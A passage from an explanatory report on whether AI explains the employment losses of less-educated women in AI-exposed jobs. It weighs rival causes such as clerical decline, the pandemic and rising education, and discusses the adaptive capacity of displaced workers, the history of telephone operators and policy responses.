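Women might also lose out because they use AI less than men in the same job. If employers prefer to hire and keep people who work faster with AI, men would gain, and they'd gain most where AI is most useful. Unlike automation, this could explain both halves of Pew's gap.

Women use AI somewhat less at work than men. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *The gender gap in AI* (2026) and found that 40% of employed men and 35% of employed women used chatbots for tasks at work. Among all adults, 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily. Similar shares had ever used one (50% of men and 47% of women). Men led by 11 points on that measure in 2024, but Pew has since changed the question. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Anderson and Park, 2026) republished the findings on October 16, six days before Pew released its employment analysis.

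Other surveys find larger differences. In a January 2026 survey of 1,500 workers by the job site ZipRecruiter, 57% of women and 46% of men said they rarely or never used AI at work (*Record-High Women's Employment Meets the AI Stress Test*). Only 14% of the women said their employer had given them extensive AI training, compared with 24% of the men. The training gap might matter more than the gap in use, because it suggests some employers are preparing men for different work. But it could just reflect the different jobs women and men hold.

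A gap of this size can't do much by itself. Imagine an occupation with 100 women and 100 men, in which 35 of the women and 40 of the men use AI. To give AI a very large effect, suppose that the number of users grows by 10% and the number of non-users falls by 10%:

women: 35 × 1.1 + 65 × 0.9 = 97

men: 40 × 1.1 + 60 × 0.9 = 98

The gap is one percentage point. Among the least educated workers, Pew's gap grows by 18 points for each point of exposure.

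Within the same occupation, the difference between men's and women's AI use is probably larger than Pew's five points, because women are more likely than men to have the office jobs where chatbots are useful, yet they use them less. In the Danish study that the OECD cites, the difference within occupations was 20 points. If 20 of the 100 women in the example used AI instead of 35, the employment gap there would be four points, which is still far too small to explain the actual gap.

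The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Pew's later period starts in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few employers could have been choosing staff by how well they used it. And it isn't clear that using AI protects anyone's job. A bookkeeper who uses it to get twice as much done may make a colleague's job unnecessary, or her own.

Women's lower use may partly come from their attitudes to AI. Peck (2026), in *Women don't like AI. They have reasons*, cites a Morgan Stanley poll of 2,000 consumers. Among men, positive views of AI outnumbered negative ones by 30 points, while among women, negative views led by 1 point. The bank didn't ask about the labor market, so the poll is evidence of attitudes only. Peck also cites LeanIn, a women's advocacy group, which has found that colleagues often criticize women for using AI and praise men for it. If that is common, women could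 gain less than men from the same amount of AI use.

### Men's larger share of new AI jobs

AI also creates jobs, and most of them go to men. *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (Axios, 2026) reports LinkedIn's finding that women made up 26% of US hires into AI roles in 2025, compared with half of hires into other roles. Men got 82% of the new jobs titled "member of technical staff", which is a common title at AI labs and had median listed pay of $223,000. Data annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from, were split about evenly between men and women, and their median pay was $51,000. *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the typical AI job listing offered about $177,000, compared with about $80,000 for the typical non-AI listing.

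Men's lead in AI hiring matters for pay, but it's a poor explanation of Pew's gap. CIO Dive reports that 91% of AI jobs went to people with at least a bachelor's degree, so if that lead caused the gap, the gap should be widest among graduates. Pew found almost no gap among them.

There also aren't enough of these jobs to explain the gap. Kimbrough (2025), in *How AI is Changing the Workforce*, put AI specialists at 0.8% of LinkedIn's US members. The World Economic Forum (2026) counts 1.3 million new AI-related jobs worldwide in two years. Pew's older study implies that about 76 million men and 70 million women were working in the US in 2022. Even if all 1.3 million jobs had been in the US and 74% had gone to men, they would have added only about 1.3% to men's employment and 0.5% to women's.

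Women's employment can grow faster than men's even when women make up a low share of hires. Suppose an occupation has 800 men and 200 women and adds 100 people, 26 of them women. Men's employment grows by 9% and women's by 13%, because women's 26% share of the new jobs is higher than their 20% share of the existing ones. LinkedIn compared women's share of the new hires with their share of hires elsewhere, but to know whether AI hiring widens the gap within an occupation, you'd need to compare it with their share of the people already working there.

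### The long decline of clerical work

Women were losing clerical jobs long before chatbots could have been the cause. The number of jobs for secretaries and administrative assistants fell by more than 1.6 million, or almost 40%, between 2000 and about 2020, according to the federal data in Basic Income Today's *More than 1.6 million secretarial and administrative-assistant jobs have vanished since 2000*.

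That series is hard to extend to the present because the available counts come from different sources and don't cover the same jobs. The figures in the series imply that about 2.5 million of these jobs were left. The Census Bureau's *Administrative Professionals Day Recognizes 2% of U.S. Workforce* (2022) gives 2.78 million workers, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* gives 3.45 million jobs in 2024. The increase of more than a third from the first count to the last therefore doesn't show that secretarial work grew.

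The Labor Department expects the number to fall by only 12,400, or less than half a percent, between 2024 and 2034. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), Emily Rolen, an economist who works on these projections at BLS, told reporters that technology had been limiting demand for office staff over several rounds of projections. The examples included word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling apps, all of which offices had before ChatGPT.

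The most useful evidence comes from Abel and Deitz (2020), who found for the New York Fed that women had lost a significant number of administrative support jobs while men had not. That is close to Pew's pattern, and it was already there before the pandemic. The number of women in clerical and similar "pink-collar" jobs fell from more than 10 million in the early 2000s to 7.5 million by 2019, CBS News reported at the time.

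A fall from 10 million to 7.5 million over 19 years is about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the number of women in these jobs would have dropped by another 9% in the roughly six years between Pew's two periods, even without AI. This figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's −9.5%, which is a difference between more and less exposed jobs, but it shows that the earlier trend was large enough to matter. The main weakness of this estimate is that much of the loss happened around 2000, so the decline may have been slower than 1.5% a year by the time Pew's data begin.

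One possible reason women left these jobs while men stayed is that some women found better work. *The Quiet Revolution and the Decline of Routine Jobs*, a Federal Reserve working paper, describes women moving from routine clerical roles into high-skill professions between 1970 and 2000, and examines how much of the decline in routine jobs came from women's choices about work rather than employers' needs. Abel found that in more recent years women had moved into health care more than men had, though a growing share of both sexes had ended up in low-skilled service jobs or stopped working.

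About 34% of secretaries and administrative assistants are 55 or older, compared with 23% of all workers, according to KLKN-TV's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*. If employers don't replace some of those who retire, fewer women will hold these jobs, even without layoffs.

Women leaving for other work could also explain men's gains, which automation doesn't. Suppose an office has 90 women and 10 men at its front desks. Nine women leave for hospital jobs, and the employer replaces them with six women and three men. Women's employment there falls by 3% and men's rises by 30%, partly because so few men worked there before, but the office still needs the same number of receptionists.

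Some evidence suggests that women have been moving toward less exposed work. Using CPS data, ZipRecruiter found that between 2019 and 2025 women's employment grew by 31% in transportation, warehousing and utilities, and by 16.5% in construction. In the first sector, women's share rose from 23.1% to 25.7%, which implies that men's employment grew by only about 14%. Growth like this would raise women's line at the low end of Pew's exposure scale and make it slope downward, even if nothing had changed in offices.

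ZipRecruiter's figures group women by industry and Pew's by occupation, so a woman who does payroll for a building firm counts as a construction worker in ZipRecruiter's figures and as a payroll clerk in Pew's. ZipRecruiter's percentages also start from small numbers of women. Some women may be choosing trades because they expect AI to take over office jobs, in which case AI would be a cause even without replacing anyone.

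The long decline of clerical work fits Pew's results best among the explanations that don't involve AI. It affects AI-exposed jobs held by women without degrees, goes back decades, and can explain men's gains as well as women's losses. Pew could test this explanation by excluding clerical occupations and measuring how much of the gap remains.

### The pandemic

The pandemic fell in the three years that Pew left out. It closed front desks and schools, and some women who stopped working in 2020 may never have gone back to the same job. Men in the same occupations would have lost jobs too, but if they returned more often, a gap that opened in 2020 would show up in 2023.

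ZipRecruiter reports that the share of women in the labor force is back to around its 2019 level, while the share of men is still below its 2019 level. So the pandemic can't have produced the gap by keeping women out of work in general, but it could have changed which jobs they hold. For example, a receptionist whose dental office closed in April 2020 may have become a home health aide that summer and stayed. That would lower the growth of women's employment in a more exposed occupation and raise it in a less exposed one.

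Among young workers, an estimated two-fifths or so of the later decline in exposed jobs was the pandemic wearing off. Office jobs held up well in 2020 because people could do many of them from home. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 left their relative employment below its 2018–19 level, and almost all of that drop came after November 2022.

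The decline continued for more than three years after exposed jobs were back at their old level. A decline caused only by the pandemic should have stopped at that point. This is a good argument against the pandemic as the main cause of young workers' losses, but it doesn't show when the gap between women and men opened.

### Rising education

More workers have degrees than in 2017–19, and that alone can make it look as if women without degrees are losing jobs exposed to AI. When a secretary without a degree retires and a woman with a degree replaces her, the number of women in the job stays the same, but the number without degrees falls by one.

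This affects exposed jobs more because graduates are already common in them. The table uses two invented occupations. In each, the number of women stays at 200 while the number of graduates grows by 15%.

| | Less exposed job | More exposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Women with degrees | 20 → 23 (+15%) | 80 → 92 (+15%) |
| Women without degrees | 180 → 177 (−2%) | 120 → 108 (−10%) |
| All women | 200 → 200 (0%) | 200 → 200 (0%) |

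Growth does not vary with exposure among women overall or among women with degrees. Among women without degrees, it falls by about eight points as exposure rises. Pew's results for women are very similar, so the steep decline among less educated women could, in principle, come entirely from better educated women replacing them.

Rising education could explain most of the women's half of the gap but none of the men's. If male graduates were replacing men without degrees in the same way, the number of less educated men should also have grown more slowly in exposed jobs, but it grew faster. Something else would have to increase the number of men in those jobs by enough to outweigh the effect of education.

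Education is also the only rival explanation that substantially changes the Stanford results. The team compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles, then repeated the comparison while controlling for other features of each occupation. Controlling for the share of graduates, for example, roughly means comparing more and less exposed jobs with similar shares of graduates. An estimate of −0.18 means that employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

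| What the comparison controls for | Estimate, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.18 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −0.17 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −0.15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −0.09 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and graduates together | −0.08 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate to −0.09 and makes it much less certain. The smaller estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.20 to slightly above zero. In a second sample, of firms with records since 2021, the same control shrinks the estimate from −0.19 to −0.06, and it is no longer significant.

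Something unrelated to AI, such as the disruption of schools and colleges during the pandemic, may have hurt occupations with many graduates. The true effect of exposure would then be closer to −0.09. Or AI may be best at the kind of formal knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the true effect is closer to −0.18. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few good comparisons.

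The estimates in the table combine young women and men, so they show which rival explanations could account for young workers losing exposed jobs, but not why women would lose more of them than men. An explanation that doesn't account for the overall losses could still account for the gap between the sexes if it affects women and men differently.

### Interest rates, remote work and fewer job openings

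The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the effects of the two on hiring are easy to confuse. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and firms that borrow less tend to hire less.

But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, is very sensitive because people borrow to build, but it has low AI exposure. Higher rates should therefore have hurt the least exposed jobs more, which is why controlling for rates barely changes the Stanford estimate. The control may miss some of the effect on office work, because it relies on how jobs responded to interest rates before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods.

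Higher interest rates might help explain why Smith found men's employment falling in the least exposed occupations, many of which are in construction. They don't explain the gap between men and women within those occupations, unless builders cut men's jobs and kept women's.

Remote work could reduce hiring of beginners, who are harder to train at a distance, and it makes jobs easier to move to another country. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for a good part of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of junior staff. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained after accounting for remote work. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings.

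Remote work is unlikely to explain the gap in the jobs that matter most here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists among the highly exposed occupations that people mostly can't do from home. Even among occupations that people mostly can't do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the exposed ones. If remote work helped mothers stay in other office jobs, it might even have narrowed the gap between women and men there, and a return to the office would widen it again.

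The remaining possible cause is a general shortage of openings. Since 2022, firms have been hiring less but also losing fewer people, at every age and level of exposure. Slower hiring hurts anyone who needs a new job, including people finishing school and people returning after caring for a child. If women more often return to work after a break, they would fall behind men who never left, and the insurer in the earlier example would end up with the same gap whether it froze hiring because of a chatbot or a bad year. But a shortage of openings should produce a gap among graduates too, and it doesn't explain why men without degrees gained in exposed jobs.

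### Why workers without degrees might be hit harder

Graduates have the most exposed jobs, so if AI is part of the cause, it seems odd at first that the gap is among workers without degrees.

The payroll records suggest that education may be a reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall but exposure to AI made little difference. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. In this second group, the losses extended to workers as old as 30, perhaps because experience protects them less.

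That seems plausible for clerical work. A lawyer with ten years of practice has learned which arguments a local judge dislikes, information a chatbot lacks. File clerks also get faster with experience, but much of their job follows written rules that software can follow too. The Stanford team found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on know-how learned on the job, even after controlling for education.

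The other half of their theory fits less well. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, which they measure partly by how much formal education an occupation requires. By that measure, lawyers should be more vulnerable than file clerks. The pattern also stopped being significant once they controlled for the share of graduates.

Even if experience does protect these workers less, losses among workers up to age 30 aren't enough to explain Pew's numbers, which cover all ages. Suppose a quarter of the women without degrees in an exposed job are under 30. If the number of older women stayed the same, the number of younger women would have to fall by 38% for the total to fall by 9.5%.

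Occupational sorting is another possible cause. Pew Research Center found that young women and men without degrees are more divided by occupation than young graduates are. If women and men without degrees also do different tasks within the same occupation, AI could affect them differently. Female and male accountants, by contrast, probably do much the same work, so AI would affect them similarly. This would explain why graduates show no gap, but it is hard to test with exposure scores because each score covers a whole occupation.

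### Evidence from places that adopted AI

If AI caused the gap, it should be larger where employers have actually started using it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their workforces use Claude. In the states with the highest use, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% after November 2022, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. That fits an effect of AI, but high-use states also differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies. The team didn't split the state results by sex.

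Researchers using ADP data couldn't compare individual firms, because ADP removes the firms' identities. Studies that do compare firms have other problems. A company that buys AI tools may already have been planning to shrink, or may be growing quickly and able to afford them. Firms may also stop hiring before they adopt AI, because they expect to need fewer people soon.

ZipRecruiter's survey doesn't suggest that AI has hit women's workplaces harder. About 62% of women said AI had had no effect on jobs or hiring at their company, compared with 49% of men. Among recent graduates, 42% of women and 53% of men said AI had reduced the number of jobs in their field. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and people who use AI less may be slower to notice its effects.

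A better test would compare clinics that installed a phone bot in, say, 2024 with similar clinics that didn't, and count the women and men at the front desk before and after. If AI is causing the gap in Pew's analysis, women's share of those jobs should fall faster at the clinics with the bot.

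## How displaced workers would fare

The harm from losing a job depends on what happens afterwards. A marketing manager in a big city with a year's savings can turn down a poor offer and wait for a better one. A 58-year-old secretary in a small college town with $1,000 in the bank may have to take the first job she finds. Their exposure scores can be almost the same, because the scores don't account for a worker's age, savings or location.

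### The adaptive capacity index

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) ranked 356 US occupations on an index of adaptive capacity, or how well their workers could manage a move to another job. These occupations cover 95.9% of the workforce. The researchers chose the index's four components because earlier studies of job loss had linked them to how well people recover.

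| Component | Measure for each occupation | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median savings and investments, minus unsecured debt | People with more savings can search for longer and suffer less financial distress |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | US job losers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44 |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills and activities of other occupations | Earnings losses were 1 to 4% smaller for each 10-point rise in transferability |
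| Local job density | Workers per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers live | In Sweden, displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings |

Savings exclude homes, cars and businesses, which people can't easily spend while they look for work. The skills measure gives more weight to similarity with occupations that BLS expects to have many jobs in 2034. Density counts all jobs in an area, not just those in the worker's own occupation.

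Manning and Aguirre combined the components by converting each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations an occupation is above or below the average. They reversed the sign for age, because having many older workers lowers an occupation's capacity, and then took a simple average. The table shows this calculation for two invented occupations.

| | Office job | Management job |
|---|---|---|
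| Savings | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Age (reversed) | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Transferable skills | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Local job density | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Average | −0.50 | +0.65 |

The last step was to rank the averages. If 20% of US workers had jobs with an average below −0.50, the office job would score 20 out of 100. Because the index is a ranking, half of all workers score above the median, however good or bad their prospects are.

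### Who has high exposure and low capacity

Manning and Aguirre compared the index with the middle version of the Eloundou exposure ratings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) were in occupations with above-median capacity, and 6.1 million (16%) were in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, those shares would be about 50% and 25%, so highly exposed workers are better placed than most.

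This seems to be the source of the estimate, which CBS News reported, that roughly 70% of exposed workers could probably move to a job with comparable earnings. The index can't support that estimate because it doesn't measure what these workers would earn in their next job. It shows only that they have more savings, more transferable skills and other such advantages than the typical worker.

Savings contribute most to the result. Their correlation with exposure is 0.59, compared with 0.43 for local job density and 0.23 for transferable skills. Exposed occupations also have slightly more older workers, which lowers their capacity a little.

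Most of the 6.1 million do clerical work. The table compares some of their occupations with equally exposed ones that score much higher on capacity. Receptionists and legal secretaries are just outside the bottom quarter.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68 | 100 | 111,000 |
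| Information security analysts | 54 | 97 | 179,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75 | 37 | 155,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

Marketing managers score 86 points higher than general secretaries on capacity to adapt, though the two jobs differ by only one point on exposure. Age is probably part of the reason, since about a third of secretaries are 55 or older. Accountants and computer programmers are well paid and have plenty of savings, but they score only moderately because their skills are specialized or because many of them are older.

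Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million workers, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a 2026 report by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. That is about 5.2 million women and 0.9 million men.

If women are 53% of the most exposed quarter, as in Pew's older study, then roughly 27% of the exposed women and 5% of the exposed men are in low-capacity occupations. This difference is good evidence for the recovery claim, and it is far larger than most estimates of the exposure gap. Still, nearly three-quarters of the women in highly exposed jobs are not in low-capacity occupations.

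### How firm the 6.1 million figure is

The size of the group depends heavily on the cut-off. Manning and Aguirre counted occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity, but there is no natural break at 25. A cut-off of 20 would exclude office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents, leaving 2.3 million workers. A cut-off of 30 would add receptionists, insurance claims clerks, interpreters and tax preparers, raising the total to 7.4 million.

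The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) has also published two different totals. The total is 6.1 million in the full paper, dated January 9, 2026, and in the Brookings report from later that month. But in the abstract on NBER's page for the book chapter, Manning and Aguirre give 3.3 million, based on 300 occupations that cover 91.9% of the workforce. The abstract is undated and there is no explanation of the difference on the page, so it isn't clear which version is later.

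The drop from 6.1 million to 3.3 million probably happened mainly because workers moved just above the bottom-quarter cut-off, not because the sample was smaller. In the 6.1 million version, 4.5 million highly exposed workers have capacity between the bottom quarter and the median, compared with 7.5 million in the 3.3 million version. Office clerks alone could account for nearly all of the change, since there are 2.5 million of them and their score of 22 is close to the cut-off.

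Both versions find that the low-capacity group consists mainly of clerical and administrative workers, so I would trust that conclusion more than either total.

### What the index can't show

The index doesn't predict who will lose a job. It describes how workers might cope if they did.

It also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. Manning and colleagues compare two computer network architects. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries, while the other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get a score of 99, but they would probably have very different experiences of losing their jobs.

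For the same reason, the index can't show whether a woman would take longer than a man to recover from losing the same job. The 86% figure depends only on which occupations women work in. In the Southtown example, where laid-off women took much longer than men to recover, the index would give the women and men the same score.

Another problem is that most of the underlying evidence comes from layoffs that affected one firm or area while similar jobs survived elsewhere. A payroll clerk's skills transfer well to bookkeeping and general office work, but that won't help much if AI reduces hiring in all three at once. The index accounts for this only as far as the BLS job projections do, and those show almost no decline in the number of secretaries.

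In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers in the US Labor Market”*, Papanikolaou (2025) argued that an earlier draft should have weighted each component by how much it helps people after a job loss. Manning and Aguirre kept the equal weights for simplicity. They report that the main pattern holds under several other ways of building the index, though scores for individual occupations are more sensitive to the method.

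Papanikolaou also questioned leaving out housing, the main form of saving for many households. His own research with Kogan and others casts some doubt on the age component. When technology replaced labor, workers' earnings losses were not systematically related to age. But older workers lost more when technology made an occupation's work more productive, because some of them lacked the skills to use it. So age may matter less for a secretary whose job disappears than for one who has to learn a new system to keep it.

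Workers who keep their jobs can also end up worse off. Allison Elias, who studies the history of office work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*See which jobs are most threatened by AI*, 2026) that secretaries often hoped new technology would free them for higher-level work, but employers often expected them to do more for the same pay or less.

### What happened to telephone operators

Learning how displaced workers fare requires following them for years. Nobody can yet do that for generative AI, but historians can do it for telephone operators, who had one of the most common jobs for American women in 1920. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until dial phones let callers connect calls themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanized exchanges serving more than half of the US network, one city at a time.

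Cities switched to dial at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare telephone operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that hadn't. They also compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. Many of the women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the next census.

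| Operators' situation up to ten years after mechanization | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8 percentage points |
| Working at all | −4 points |
| Working at all, if aged 26 or over at the start | −7 points |
| Typical pay in their occupation, if still working | About −5% |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before, if still working | +10 points |

Mechanization reduced the number of young operators by 50 to 80%, but the effect was only 8 points because most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. The women who planned to stay lost the most, and older operators were more likely to plan to stay. Today's secretaries may have more in common with those older operators than with the 18-year-olds.

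The Philadelphia Inquirer overstated the effect on employment when it wrote that displaced operators were "far more likely" than their peers never to find other work or to end up in lower-paying jobs. The employment difference was 4 percentage points overall, and censuses taken ten years apart can't show whether someone worked in the years between.

A 1933 report by the Labor Department's Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, describes what happened to 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops and eight in clerical work. The other 27, about a third, had neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less.

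Younger women who might have become operators did much better. In the cities that switched, the share of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed (+0.03 points). More of them worked as secretaries or in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers who were suddenly available.

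The employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so it can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The new jobs weren't always as good, either. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a summary of an early draft, reported that women aged 19 to 22 found similarly paid work, while those aged 16 to 18 more often ended up in lower-paying jobs.

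This is encouraging for women who haven't yet started work, but less so for clerical workers who already have jobs. It's also a single, fairly favorable case. Dial phones replaced operators but didn't affect typing or filing, so many of the women could find secretarial work instead. Secretarial work is now one of the most exposed occupations, and AI can help with much of the other office work a displaced secretary might seek. Cities also adjusted less well when the economy was weak, as in the Great Depression, or when they depended on manufacturing and had fewer suitable jobs for young women.

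### Retraining, income support and help with moving

The main proposals for displaced workers are retraining, income support and help with moving to another job. ARI (2025), a US AI policy group, lists workforce training, social safety nets, support for particular places and industries, and better data among its policy options. Manning and colleagues suggest using adaptive capacity to decide who is eligible for help with job transitions, which would make clerical workers a high priority. The evidence on whether these measures work comes mostly from other kinds of displaced workers.

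*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* found that training raised the earnings of displaced workers from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,470 a quarter on average, or nearly $6,000 a year, though workers from less exposed occupations gained more.

Among exposed workers, those who trained for AI-intensive jobs had earnings gains 29% smaller than those who chose more general training. If a receptionist gained $1,500 a quarter from a general course, a similar receptionist who trained for an AI-intensive job would gain about $1,065. That is still a decent return, but the smaller gain doesn't support steering every displaced clerk toward AI skills.

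These gains came mainly from the most recent years in the data, when employers were short of workers. If AI displaced many clerks at once, employers would have more applicants, and a training certificate might be worth much less.

Income support does more to prevent hardship than to raise later pay. In research that Manning and Aguirre review, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer for a job but had no meaningful effect on their next wage. Nine extra weeks of unemployment benefits in Austria raised the next wage by only 0.5%, and longer benefits in Germany lowered it.

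Money may still help people find a more secure job. Figueiredo and colleagues found that job loss cut the chance of having a permanent job by 19% within a year and 12% after five years. The drop was significantly smaller for people who received a lump sum, and this benefit was twice as large for those with little money to fall back on. These findings are a good argument for giving severance pay to clerical workers, many of whom have modest savings.

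Displaced workers could get help relocating or changing occupation. Relocation might help because clerical workers with low capacity to adapt make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals than elsewhere. In places such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Frankfort, Kentucky, a university or the state government dominates office work. But Moretti and Yi found that larger job markets helped displaced graduates and specialists most, so a file clerk might gain less from moving to Denver than an engineer would.

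Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who changed occupation caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned if their new jobs required more skills, but never caught up if the jobs required fewer. A program that places a laid-off secretary in a shop within a month may therefore look successful but leave her permanently worse off than a year of training as a medical technician would.
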